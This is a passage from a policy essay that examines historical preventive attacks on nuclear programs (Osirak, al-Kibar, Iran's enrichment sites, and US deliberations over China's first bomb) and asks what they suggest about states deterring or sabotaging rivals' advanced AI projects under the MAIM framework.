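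The author argues that ambiguity would keep rivals cautious without forcing European governments to escalate automatically to protect their credibility. The author also thinks threatened states will probably issue such warnings eventually anyway, and that an early warning leaves more time for the public and officials to understand the danger and for governments to negotiate. The thresholds would apply to every country, including allies, so that no government would feel singled out. The author describes them as a warning rather than a threat because the aim is cooperation that would benefit everyone. However, the author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

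Declaring thresholds early makes sense if they are going to exist anyway, since a rival can change its plans more easily before it has spent the money. Kennedy's warning over Cuba came too late for that. A European threat to attack an American data center would be hard to believe, though. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, and few people doubt that they would defend themselves, but this attack would be a matter of policy in Schelling's sense, and its target would be an ally they depend on. The author thinks France is unlikely to act before AI has substantially automated AI research.

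The proposal also reverses the combination that Altman favors. It would be fairly open about the possible responses but vague about the forbidden behavior, so an American official could learn that Europe might resort to cyberattacks without learning what the United States should stop doing. The threshold for automated research has a more immediate problem, because the leading companies said in 2026 that AI already does a good deal of their research work. If European governments announced this threshold now, they might have to explain why they weren't enforcing it, or define "substantial" so loosely that companies would have little reason to change their plans.

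## Israel's strikes on the Osirak and al-Kibar reactors

Israel has bombed two enemy nuclear reactors shortly before they could start operating, Osirak in Iraq in 1981 and al-Kibar in Syria in 2007. These are the clearest cases of a state detecting a rival's program, choosing when to act, and destroying the main facility. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer counted only one other limited attack of this kind in her 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*: the Allied-backed sabotage of a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43.

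Israel feared both reactors because a running reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium. A state can separate the plutonium chemically, in a step called reprocessing, and use it in a bomb.

### What Israel knew about Osirak

Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In the mid-1970s it tried to buy a French reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it a 70-megawatt research reactor, which produces plutonium much less efficiently. In 1980 France delivered about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade fuel, enriched to 93 percent, but a simple uranium bomb needs about twice that amount.

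There were good reasons to distrust Iraq. Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), quotes Saddam Hussein, then vice president, as calling the purchase the first step toward "an Arab atomic weapon". A former Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, later said that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, although other Iraqi witnesses have called Hamza a liar. Israel could also watch the site because, according to Air Force Magazine (2012), the director of the CIA gave it almost unlimited access to American satellite images.

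Images could not show how dangerous the reactor was. Reiter collected estimates of the plutonium it could produce in a year that differ by a factor of eight. The figures in the last column below assume that a bomb needs 5 kilograms of plutonium, his figure for an advanced design, and that nobody interfered with production.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to produce 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
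| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 1.3 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 0.6 years |

The most skeptical of these estimates came from the Congressional Research Service. Shortly after the attack, it estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection. The estimates differed this much even though the reactor was of a known type and its builders were still working there.

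Iraq would also have had to hide the work. French technicians were always at the reactor and filed daily reports, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the NPT, sent inspectors every two to four weeks. Making one bomb's worth of plutonium would have meant moving radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times and using far more fuel than research did. France controlled the fuel supply and, according to USC Dornsife, had pledged to shut the reactor down if it detected weapons work.

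Critics of these safeguards pointed out that Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors away for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid on the site. They warned that it could do so again, or black out the cameras and blame the war. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. He makes a good case that Iraq would have struggled to cheat while the French were there. But Iraq had agreed to let them inspect the site only until 1989, so Israel could reasonably worry about what would happen after they left.

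### A deadline set by radiation

Israel tried milder measures first. It appealed to France and Italy, which were both supplying equipment, to end their assistance. According to Reiter, Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory in April 1979 that damaged the reactor's core before delivery, and they may have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program. This would count as covert sabotage on MAIM's escalation ladder, and it didn't stop the project.

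In the autumn of 1980, Prime Minister Menachem Begin's cabinet voted 10 to 6 for an air strike. Some opponents thought it would endanger Israel's new peace with Egypt, and others accepted expert advice that the reactor was unsuitable for making a bomb. The heads of military intelligence and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, also had doubts.

Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the Osirak reactor in less than two minutes on June 7, 1981. Israel explained its timing the next day in the *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). It said it had learned of two possible start dates for the reactor, in early July and early September. It wrote that bombing the reactor once it was running would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and harm tens of thousands of people. No Israeli government could do that, it argued, so Israel would have had to watch while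 Iraq built its bombs.

Israel's threshold was therefore its own last opportunity to attack and had little to do with how close Iraq was to a bomb, so the strike was preventive in the terms used here. Such a threshold is easy to apply because a reactor is either running or not, but it requires the attacker to decide early. Even Iraq estimated that it would need more than two years after starting the reactor to get enough plutonium for one weapon, and France or the IAEA might have discovered the plan in that time.

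The letter also contained what became known as the Begin Doctrine, which held that Israel would not "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people" and would defend its citizens "in time, and with all the means at our disposal". When other governments criticized the strike, Begin replied that without it "another Holocaust would have happened", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025). He also said Israel would destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it, according to JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*.

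The Begin Doctrine clearly threatens attack but only vaguely defines the red line that would trigger it. Iraq could truthfully say that it had bought a research reactor under international inspection, but Israel considered the purchase weapons development because the buyer was Saddam Hussein and it believed he wanted a bomb. An enemy hoping to avoid attack could not tell from Begin's words how much nuclear research Israel would tolerate.

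Begin also claimed more than his own officials could support. He said that the raid had hit a secret underground installation where Iraq was manufacturing bombs, but an Israeli newspaper reported that military experts knew of no such place. The June 8 letter had paraphrased Saddam as saying that Iraq was building the reactor against Israel. According to JTA's *Raid on Reactor Heats Up Israel's Election Politics*, the Foreign Ministry soon told its missions to stop using this statement because officials could not find where he had said it. The letter also said that no foreign experts had been hurt, but the raid killed a French technician. The raid came three weeks before an election, and the opposition Labor Party accused the government of timing it to win votes. A government that has just bombed another country has strong reasons to overstate its evidence, though none of this proves that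 Israel's main fear was insincere.

The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak on June 19, with the United States voting in favor. *Resolution 487 (1981)* noted the IAEA's testimony that safeguards in Iraq had worked satisfactorily, and called the strike a serious threat to the whole inspection system. Iraq had accepted inspections and still lost its reactor. The Council considered Iraq entitled to compensation and called on Israel, which had not joined the NPT, to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors. It also called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof", and MAIM would rely on threats of this kind. The resolution imposed no sanctions, and Israel did not give up its doctrine of preventive strikes.

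### Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb

Supporters of the Osirak strike argue that it usefully delayed Iraq's nuclear program. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when the United States and its allies went to war with it in January 1991, and the inspections and sanctions that followed ended the program. The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* accepts that Iraq tried to start again after 1981 but credits the raid with delaying it until that war. The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) judged that the strike had been a significant setback but had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

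Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newly available Iraqi sources to reassess the strike and found that it had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to the bomb, but it also triggered a secret weapons program that within a decade brought Iraq to the threshold of being able to build a weapon. She describes Iraq's effort before the strike as "directionless and disorganized". In an article quoted by Hasan (2012) in *Iran Watch*, she dates the new program to September 1981, three months after the raid, and says that it had its own organization and staff, ample funding and a clear mandate from Saddam.

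On her account, Iraq wanted Osirak mainly for operating experience, which would be useful if it later acquired an uninspected reactor that was better at producing plutonium. This helps reconcile Saddam's ambitions with the statements of Iraqi scientists who, as Arms Control Wonk (2005) found when checking Reiter's sources, deny that the reactor was part of a secret weapons program. The scientists had reasons to make their work sound innocent, but a reactor can help a country move toward a bomb even if the bomb isn't made there.

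Reiter writes that Iraq's nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the Osirak attack to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Not all of this growth was due to the raid. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb, and he sped up the work after invading Kuwait in 1990. But there is direct evidence that the raid contributed. Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist imprisoned since 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel.

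Iraq also learned to hide its nuclear program after the raid. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while the real work went on elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their facilities. As a result, foreign governments could see much less of the program, and the raid's apparent success gave them less reason to look.

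Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends mostly on how much plutonium Osirak could have produced. In 1990, Jafar expected Iraq's centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough enriched uranium for one bomb. If Osirak would have needed 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for a bomb, Iraq would have had that plutonium between about 1991 and 2011, so the raid may have caused little or no delay. If Israel's estimate of 8 kilograms of plutonium a year was right and Iraq could have evaded inspection, the raid delayed Iraq in getting the material for a bomb by roughly a decade.

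Even in Israel's worst case, Iraq would have needed a working weapon design. Reiter notes that by 1991 its scientists had not fully solved problems such as the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core, which they would also have faced with plutonium. He concludes that the raid did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb. Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the strike, replies that the switch to enriching uranium used up resources that Iraq could have put into secret plutonium reactors. But the secret reactor Iraq planned never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq apparently started planning it because it had lost Osirak.

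The evidence that the raid made Iraq more determined is stronger than the evidence that it gained Israel much time. Whatever time it gained proved valuable because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost a war, which nobody could have planned for in 1981. *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) reports that Braut-Hegghammer also thought Iraq's circumstances were unusual and warned against using them to predict the effect of other strikes.

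### Finding the reactor at al-Kibar

The Begin Doctrine did not deter Syria from building a reactor in its eastern desert, starting in about 2001. Syria went to great lengths to hide the reactor, as a government would if it took the threat of attack seriously but thought it could avoid being caught.

In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials described how they found the Syrian reactor. Information obtained in 2001 suggested that Syrian officials had been in contact with North Korean nuclear specialists since about 1997. By 2003, U.S. intelligence agencies thought the two countries were probably cooperating on something nuclear, but they didn't know what or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. A search of satellite images then revealed a large, unidentified building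 near the Euphrates, at a place the Americans called al-Kibar.

Syria had put a false roof and thin outer walls around the reactor hall at al-Kibar to hide its shape, and analysts could see no large ventilation system or power supply in satellite images. They identified the building as a reactor from several dozen photographs, taken on the ground and inside it, that American agencies acquired in the spring of 2007. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images to confirm that the photographs showed the same building. The reactor was much like the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes its plutonium. American officials would not say who supplied the photographs, but President George W. Bush later wrote that they came from a foreign intelligence partner.

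Identifying one building had therefore taken about six years, even with early knowledge of who was involved and, from 2005, roughly where to look. Satellites were useful mainly after someone had obtained evidence from inside.

### One set of evidence, two thresholds

American intelligence agencies gave the president four judgments, each with a level of confidence. The levels below applied at the time of the strike.

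| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor was for a weapons program | Low |

Officials told reporters that the agencies did believe the reactor was part of a weapons program. It had no power lines, was poorly suited to research and seemed to have no use except making plutonium. But the agencies had found no reprocessing plant in the area and no sign of work on a warhead, and they couldn't say where Syria would get fuel for the reactor. They gave the judgment "low confidence" because it had little direct evidence behind it and rested mostly on ruling out other explanations, not because they thought a weapons program was unlikely.

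Public statements can obscure this distinction. In the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the day of the briefing, the administration said it had "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. That statement alone did not make clear how thin the direct evidence was. The officials at the briefing said that earlier experience had taught them to separate evidence from assessment. They didn't name the experience, but five years earlier the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist.

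Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush refused, explaining in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would say it had a weapons program. He preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force to get Syria to dismantle or permanently disable the reactor before it ran.

Israel had a lower threshold than the United States. Its government regarded any Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to the country's existence, so the reactor alone was enough to justify an attack. According to the background briefing, Israel neither asked for nor received an American "green light". The two governments had exchanged intelligence on the site and largely agreed about what was there, but they disagreed about how much a government needs to know about a rival's purpose before it attacks. Under MAIM,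 likewise, the rival that demanded the least proof would set the effective threshold.

As at Osirak, the reactor's completion set the deadline for a strike. In early August 2007, Syria finished the pipeline and pump house that would supply cooling water. After that, analysts expected no further outward sign before the reactor started. Testing would probably take weeks or months, but they had to assume that Syria could start the reactor at any time. Israel destroyed it early on September 6, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

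### Silence after the strike

Begin announced the Osirak raid the day after it happened, but Israel didn't officially admit to the 2007 al-Kibar strike until 2018. The Bush administration briefed 22 members of Congress in autumn 2007 but told the public nothing until April 2008. It feared that if outside sources confirmed the destruction of a reactor, Syria would feel great pressure to retaliate, which might lead to a wider war.

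Syria had its own reason to keep quiet, since complaining about the loss of a secret reactor would have meant admitting that it had built one. It denied that the site was nuclear, demolished what was left on October 10 and put up a new building there. It did not retaliate. The silence let President Bashar al-Assad hold back without looking weak, although it is uncertain whether he would have fought if Israel had boasted about the strike.

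A state that sabotaged an AI project might want to stay silent to give its rival the same way out. This would be easiest if the project also embarrassed the rival. Silence would be harder to maintain if the target were an American company, because customers and investors would ask why its models had stopped working. Silence also weakens deterrence, because other states can't learn from a punishment they don't hear about. The Bush administration seems to have recognized this, since it hoped that disclosing the al-Kibar strike in 2008 would put pressure on Iran and North Korea.

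As far as is publicly known, Syria never rebuilt the reactor. This makes the al-Kibar strike a more convincing success than the one on Osirak, though given the low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, nobody can say how close it was to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests the outcomes may have differed because a country with little nuclear industry may find the cost of starting again unacceptable and may have trouble finding another supplier. Syria had relied on North Korean help, and from 2011 it was also fighting a civil war.

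### How an AI project would differ

In both cases Israel could destroy the most important part of the program by bombing a single building. Stopping a country's AI research would probably take attacks on several sites and companies, even though the largest training runs depend on a few clusters.

An attacker would also lack a clear deadline. Bombing a data center doesn't become more dangerous to people nearby once a training run begins. The nearest equivalent to a reactor's start-up may be when the developer finishes a model and copies it elsewhere, since destroying the original would then achieve little. But that moment has no visible sign like Syria's water pipeline. An attacker might therefore strike far too early for fear of missing it, or keep putting off the decision because it felt no deadline.

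Unlike the Osirak reactor, a trained AI model can be restored from copies, which its developer can store in other cities or countries. Sabotage that corrupts a model might therefore set a project back only to its last saved version. Chips are closer to reactors in this respect, because a company that loses them has to buy more. Osirak stayed destroyed partly because France declined to rebuild it, even though Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay. Destroying a data center would have a similar effect only if the victim could not get new chips, which depends on who controls the supply.

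Iraq and Syria were weaker than Israel and had no nuclear weapons. Iraq was already at war with Iran in 1981, and Syria chose not to respond in 2007. Braut-Hegghammer observes that states have attacked enemies they suspected of developing a nuclear option, rather than adversaries about to acquire the weapons. MAIM is mainly meant to restrain the United States and China, which already have nuclear weapons and could retaliate in many other ways.

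Even a successful strike might have to be repeated. The Arms Control Association warns that a state that attacks a nuclear program must be ready to do so again, perhaps many times. Braut-Hegghammer expects strikes to be least effective against countries that have already mastered the technology, because they can rebuild faster and their leaders have more invested in continuing. The United States and China are both in that position in AI. After an attack, their researchers would still know how to build the next model, and their governments might be much more willing to pay for it, as Jafar found in 1981.

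## Iran's nuclear program and China's in the early 1960s

Iran and China are closer to the AI case than Iraq and Syria were. Iran's enrichment plants had both civilian and military uses and gradually brought the country closer to a bomb, so no single event, such as a reactor's start-up, set a deadline for an attack. China was a large power, and the United States considered attacking its nuclear program for years before letting it succeed.

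### How the line on Iran moved

Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, if they enrich the uranium further, material for a bomb.

In the early 2000s, the United States wanted Iran not to enrich uranium at all. Iran started enriching to about 3.5 percent in 2006 and to 20 percent in 2010, and foreign governments began to worry more about how much enriched uranium it had. Netanyahu's 2012 red line limited the stockpile to roughly one bomb's worth of 20 percent material. How quickly a country could enrich enough uranium for a bomb depends on its centrifuges as well as its enrichment level and stockpile.

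Breakout time combines all of these. Barnett and Scher borrowed the term for AI, but in its original sense it is the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In its simplest form,

*T* = *W* / *C*,

where *W* is the enrichment work still to be done and *C* is the work that the country's centrifuges can do in a year. Engineers measure both in separative work units (SWU). The table applies standard enrichment formulas to 28 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, about enough for one bomb, and assumes 5,060 of Iran's oldest centrifuges working at 0.9 SWU a year each.

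| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work remaining | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 6,100 kg | 5,400 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,500 SWU | 4 months |
| 20% | 150 kg | 290 SWU | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 49 kg | 60 SWU | 5 days |

These figures are rough because they depend on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste and don't include the time needed to rearrange the machines. They still show that most of the enrichment work comes early. A country with enough uranium enriched to 60 percent has done about 99 percent of the work.

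The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited Iran to about 5,060 working centrifuges at its main plant, 3.67 percent enrichment and about 200 kilograms of enriched uranium. That stock was a quarter of the amount needed for a bomb, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. Under the table's assumptions, this would have taken nearly 12 months, close to the one-year breakout time that the Obama administration wanted.

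President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year and was enriching to 60 percent by April 2021. In July 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks. By then the breakout time was too short to serve as a trigger, because any government that was going to act on it would already have done so.

Breakout time also leaves out the work of turning the material into a weapon, which could take many more months. American intelligence agencies therefore paid close attention to whether Iran's leaders had decided to build one. In March 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. The leadership's decision was the indicator most relevant to the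 danger but also the hardest to observe, because Khamenei could change his mind without any uranium being moved.

### Stuxnet

Iran's adversaries tried covert sabotage long before they bombed its nuclear sites. Stuxnet was a computer worm that made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin too fast and then too slowly, while the control system kept showing normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has publicly admitted responsibility.

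The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz, or 11 percent. How much time this gained is less clear. Obama administration officials privately estimated a delay of 18 months to two years, but Iran replaced the broken machines within months and produced more low-enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Skeptics of the officials' estimate probably have the better case on output, although nobody can measure whether Iran would have expanded faster without the worm.

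Stuxnet corresponds to the second rung of MAIM's escalation ladder. It did little to warn Iran, because it was hidden well enough that Iranian engineers could blame the failures on bad parts or poor workmanship.

A more obvious attack in April 2021 had a worse result. An explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and announced two days later that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent. It may have wanted to do so anyway, as leverage in talks with Washington, but the sabotage gave it a reason to take its largest step yet toward weapons-grade material.

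### The strikes of June 2025

IAEA inspectors knew a great deal about Iran's uranium just before Israel attacked. They reported that Iran had 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 percent in mid-May 2025, about 50 percent more than in February. On June 12, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, partly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. But Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said a few days later that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

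Israel began bombing on June 13. It said it had intelligence that Iran was secretly working on weapons and could have a bomb within months. Trump said he didn't care about Gabbard's testimony and thought Iran had been very close to a weapon. As with Syria's reactor, Israel acted on a lower threshold than American agencies had been using. But this time the United States joined the attack nine days later, dropping fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and firing cruise missiles at Isfahan.

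The attacks destroyed Natanz's above-ground enrichment plant and probably wrecked most of the centrifuges underground there and at Fordow. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Trump said the program had been "obliterated", but a preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the attacks had delayed it by only months. The Pentagon later put the delay at one to two years. These estimates partly measure different things, because rebuilding a large enrichment industry would take much longer than making one bomb from hidden material with a few surviving centrifuges.

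### What became harder to see

The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the estimate is for June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began, and the agency has been unable to establish the stockpile's size, composition or location since. Some of it may be buried in the tunnels where Iran stored it.

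The bombing also kept inspectors from seeing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that Iran declared the plant on June 12, the day before inspectors were due to visit. Diplomats think the plant is in tunnels that the strikes targeted, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed its location or condition.

The IAEA (2025) told its board in November that inspectors had returned to many facilities the attacks had not hit. But on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The first strikes killed Khamenei, and later ones hit nuclear sites again, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. His death made the old intelligence about his intentions much less useful, since someone else would now make the decision.

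The heaviest fighting ended in April, but inspectors did not regain access. Before June 2025, they had been at Iranian sites almost every day. In the three months to mid-November 2026, they visited only the Bushehr power plant, twice, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and accuses its enemies of using the agency's legal authority as cover for strikes. In November, the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, according to Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program* (2026).

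The strikes set back the known program. Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities. But governments that had known the size of the stockpile to within a fraction of a kilogram now have to guess how much is left and where it is, so another decision to attack would rest on weaker evidence.

Satellite images show more traffic than ever before at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, but analysts can't tell from them whether Iran has installed centrifuges there, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Iran : Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise* (2026). Iran denies any nuclear activity at the site and has not answered the IAEA's request for access. On November 26, Trump said the United States would "absolutely" hit Pickaxe Mountain if it resumed strikes, but added that "we haven't seen any real activity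 there" (quoted in Rai, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*, 2026). Observed activity at the mountain does not appear to be the trigger. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail* describes a threat that depends instead on whether the talks fail.

### How far the analogy with Iran holds

In September 2025, between the two rounds of strikes on Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against the country. The comparison supports their claim that states will attack a rival's dangerous technology before it is finished. Iran's program had civilian uses and advanced gradually, and American intelligence had not found that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Two governments still moved from covert sabotage to open bombing.

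Iran's case gives much less support to the claim that threats of sabotage or attack deter. Iran raised its uranium enrichment from 3.5 to 60 percent during 15 years of sabotage, assassinations and public warnings. As far as anyone knows, it held back from building a weapon, and fear of attack may have contributed. If so, the threats deterred Iran from building a weapon but didn't keep it from getting close. An equivalent result in AI would be a laboratory that automated nearly all of its research but kept a few people in charge.

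Inspectors also gave Iran's adversaries measurements that AI rivals lack. Governments could calculate a breakout time because physicists know exactly how much work it takes to enrich uranium from 60 percent to 90 percent. Nobody knows how much research separates today's models from superintelligence, so *W* in the equation would be a guess. A rival's *C* would also be hard to estimate.

Like Iraq and Syria, Iran was much weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons, but the war had killed 23 American service members by late November 2026.

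### American plans to stop China's bomb

China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955, and by 1961 the US government regarded this as a serious threat. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) gives the fullest account of what his administration considered doing about it, drawing on declassified documents.

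Some early ideas involved no force. In September 1961, a State Department official suggested helping India test a bomb first, so that China's would seem less impressive. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused, saying it would start the United States down "a jungle path from which I see no exit", but he approved a propaganda campaign to portray the Chinese program as behind schedule.

In January 1963, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA director that the president considered a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. That April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed possible ways to coerce China into accepting a nuclear test ban, including sabotage, a naval blockade, conventional air raids on nuclear sites, an invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But in their covering memo, they called overt force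 "unrealistic" and warned of retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone.

Planning continued anyway. In September 1963, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos to the mainland. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. He wanted to avoid a repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba. The Pentagon also drew up a plan for a conventional bombing campaign, but it required so many flights that the Joint Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

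Bundy later dismissed all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The bombing plan makes that hard to accept, though no evidence shows that Kennedy had decided to attack before his assassination in November 1963.

The planners would also have struggled to choose the right targets. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as every other nuclear power's had, and they mistook part of the Baotou complex for a plutonium reactor. China was instead enriching uranium at Lanzhou. American officials thought that the Lanzhou plant had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages needed to make weapons-grade uranium, but in mid-1963 the plant was months away from producing enough for a bomb. In late 1963, a Taiwanese pilot tried to fly a spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou to learn whether the supposed reactor was running and therefore off limits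 to attack, but the mission failed.

### The approach to Moscow

American officials hoped for Soviet help because the Soviet Union had fallen out with China and stopped aiding its nuclear program. Soviet approval would have made Chinese retaliation less likely and an attack easier to justify to other countries. In May 1963, Bundy proposed a private exchange on the subject to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who declined.

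Kennedy tried again in July, when Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a limited test ban. Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would "take Soviet action or ... accept U.S. action" against the Chinese program. Harriman got the test ban, but Khrushchev would not discuss measures against China and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". Khrushchev also had political reasons to refuse, since a leak that he was plotting with the Americans against another communist state would have badly damaged him.

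### Why Washington let the test happen

In 1963, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, produced the civilian government's first careful analysis of what a Chinese bomb would mean. He concluded that the bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. The United States could strike China, but China could not strike back at American territory, so he expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious and value the bomb mainly as protection against attack. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the study argued that even intercontinental missiles would not remove this imbalance.

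Johnson then studied the options for an attack, finishing in April 1964. An air strike would require too many flights, and a 100-man sabotage team could do great damage but not destroy a facility completely. Washington might not know all the targets. A successful attack would delay the program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with better air defenses. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

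On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China test a nuclear bomb rather than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action. Johnson and his advisers left open an attack if war broke out with China for other reasons, and a joint effort with Moscow. Ten days later, National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy approached Soviet Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin again and found that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on October 16. The CIA had written the day before that a test could come at any time but would probably come within six to eight months. The agency learned from the debris that the bomb had used uranium.

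Burr and Richelson think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the question, but the president had rejected acting alone before the last approach to Dobrynin. He was running for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep the Vietnam War from becoming a war with China. Robert Johnson's analysis may also have made the Chinese threat easier for him to tolerate, although it is unclear how much of it he read.

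The cautious forecast turned out to be more accurate than Kennedy's fears. Burr and Richelson believe an attack would have done far more harm than good. But restraint also had a downside. One American arms control official argued in December 1964 that the analysis gave too little weight to how an attack might discourage other countries from building bombs. India, which had fought a border war with China in 1962, tested a nuclear device in 1974.

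Robert Johnson thought the United States could live with a Chinese bomb because American superiority would last. The important question for MAIM is whether a rival would see superintelligence the same way. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect one state's superintelligence to end that kind of security for every other state, and a government that agreed with them would have much more reason to accept the risks of an attack. But Kennedy also thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, before anyone had studied whether he was right.

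### When states attack nuclear programs

A few famous cases could mislead readers about how often states attack nuclear programs. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The count includes wartime raids, such as Iraq's attacks on Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor in the 1980s.

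In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps compiled a dataset of cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear program. They found that the main influence on these decisions was how threatened a state felt by the prospect of that country getting the bomb. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the country before, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845 (standard error 1.006). Other researchers reproduced these figures in 2020 using the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases or variables.

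Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking. If this applied to AI, it would support MAIM's claim that rivals will act despite the risks, and a leading state could not count on threats of retaliation to protect its data centers.

The American debate over China is a reason for caution about that finding. The United States had fought China in Korea, China was highly autocratic, and the two countries' interests clashed almost everywhere in Asia. All three conditions were present, and Washington considered an attack but decided against it, partly because of the risk of retaliation and a wider war. The findings also only partly fit the usual MAIM scenario, in which China sabotages an American project. The two countries have fought before and their interests still conflict, but the target would be a democracy that already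 has nuclear weapons.

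## Deciding on ambiguous evidence

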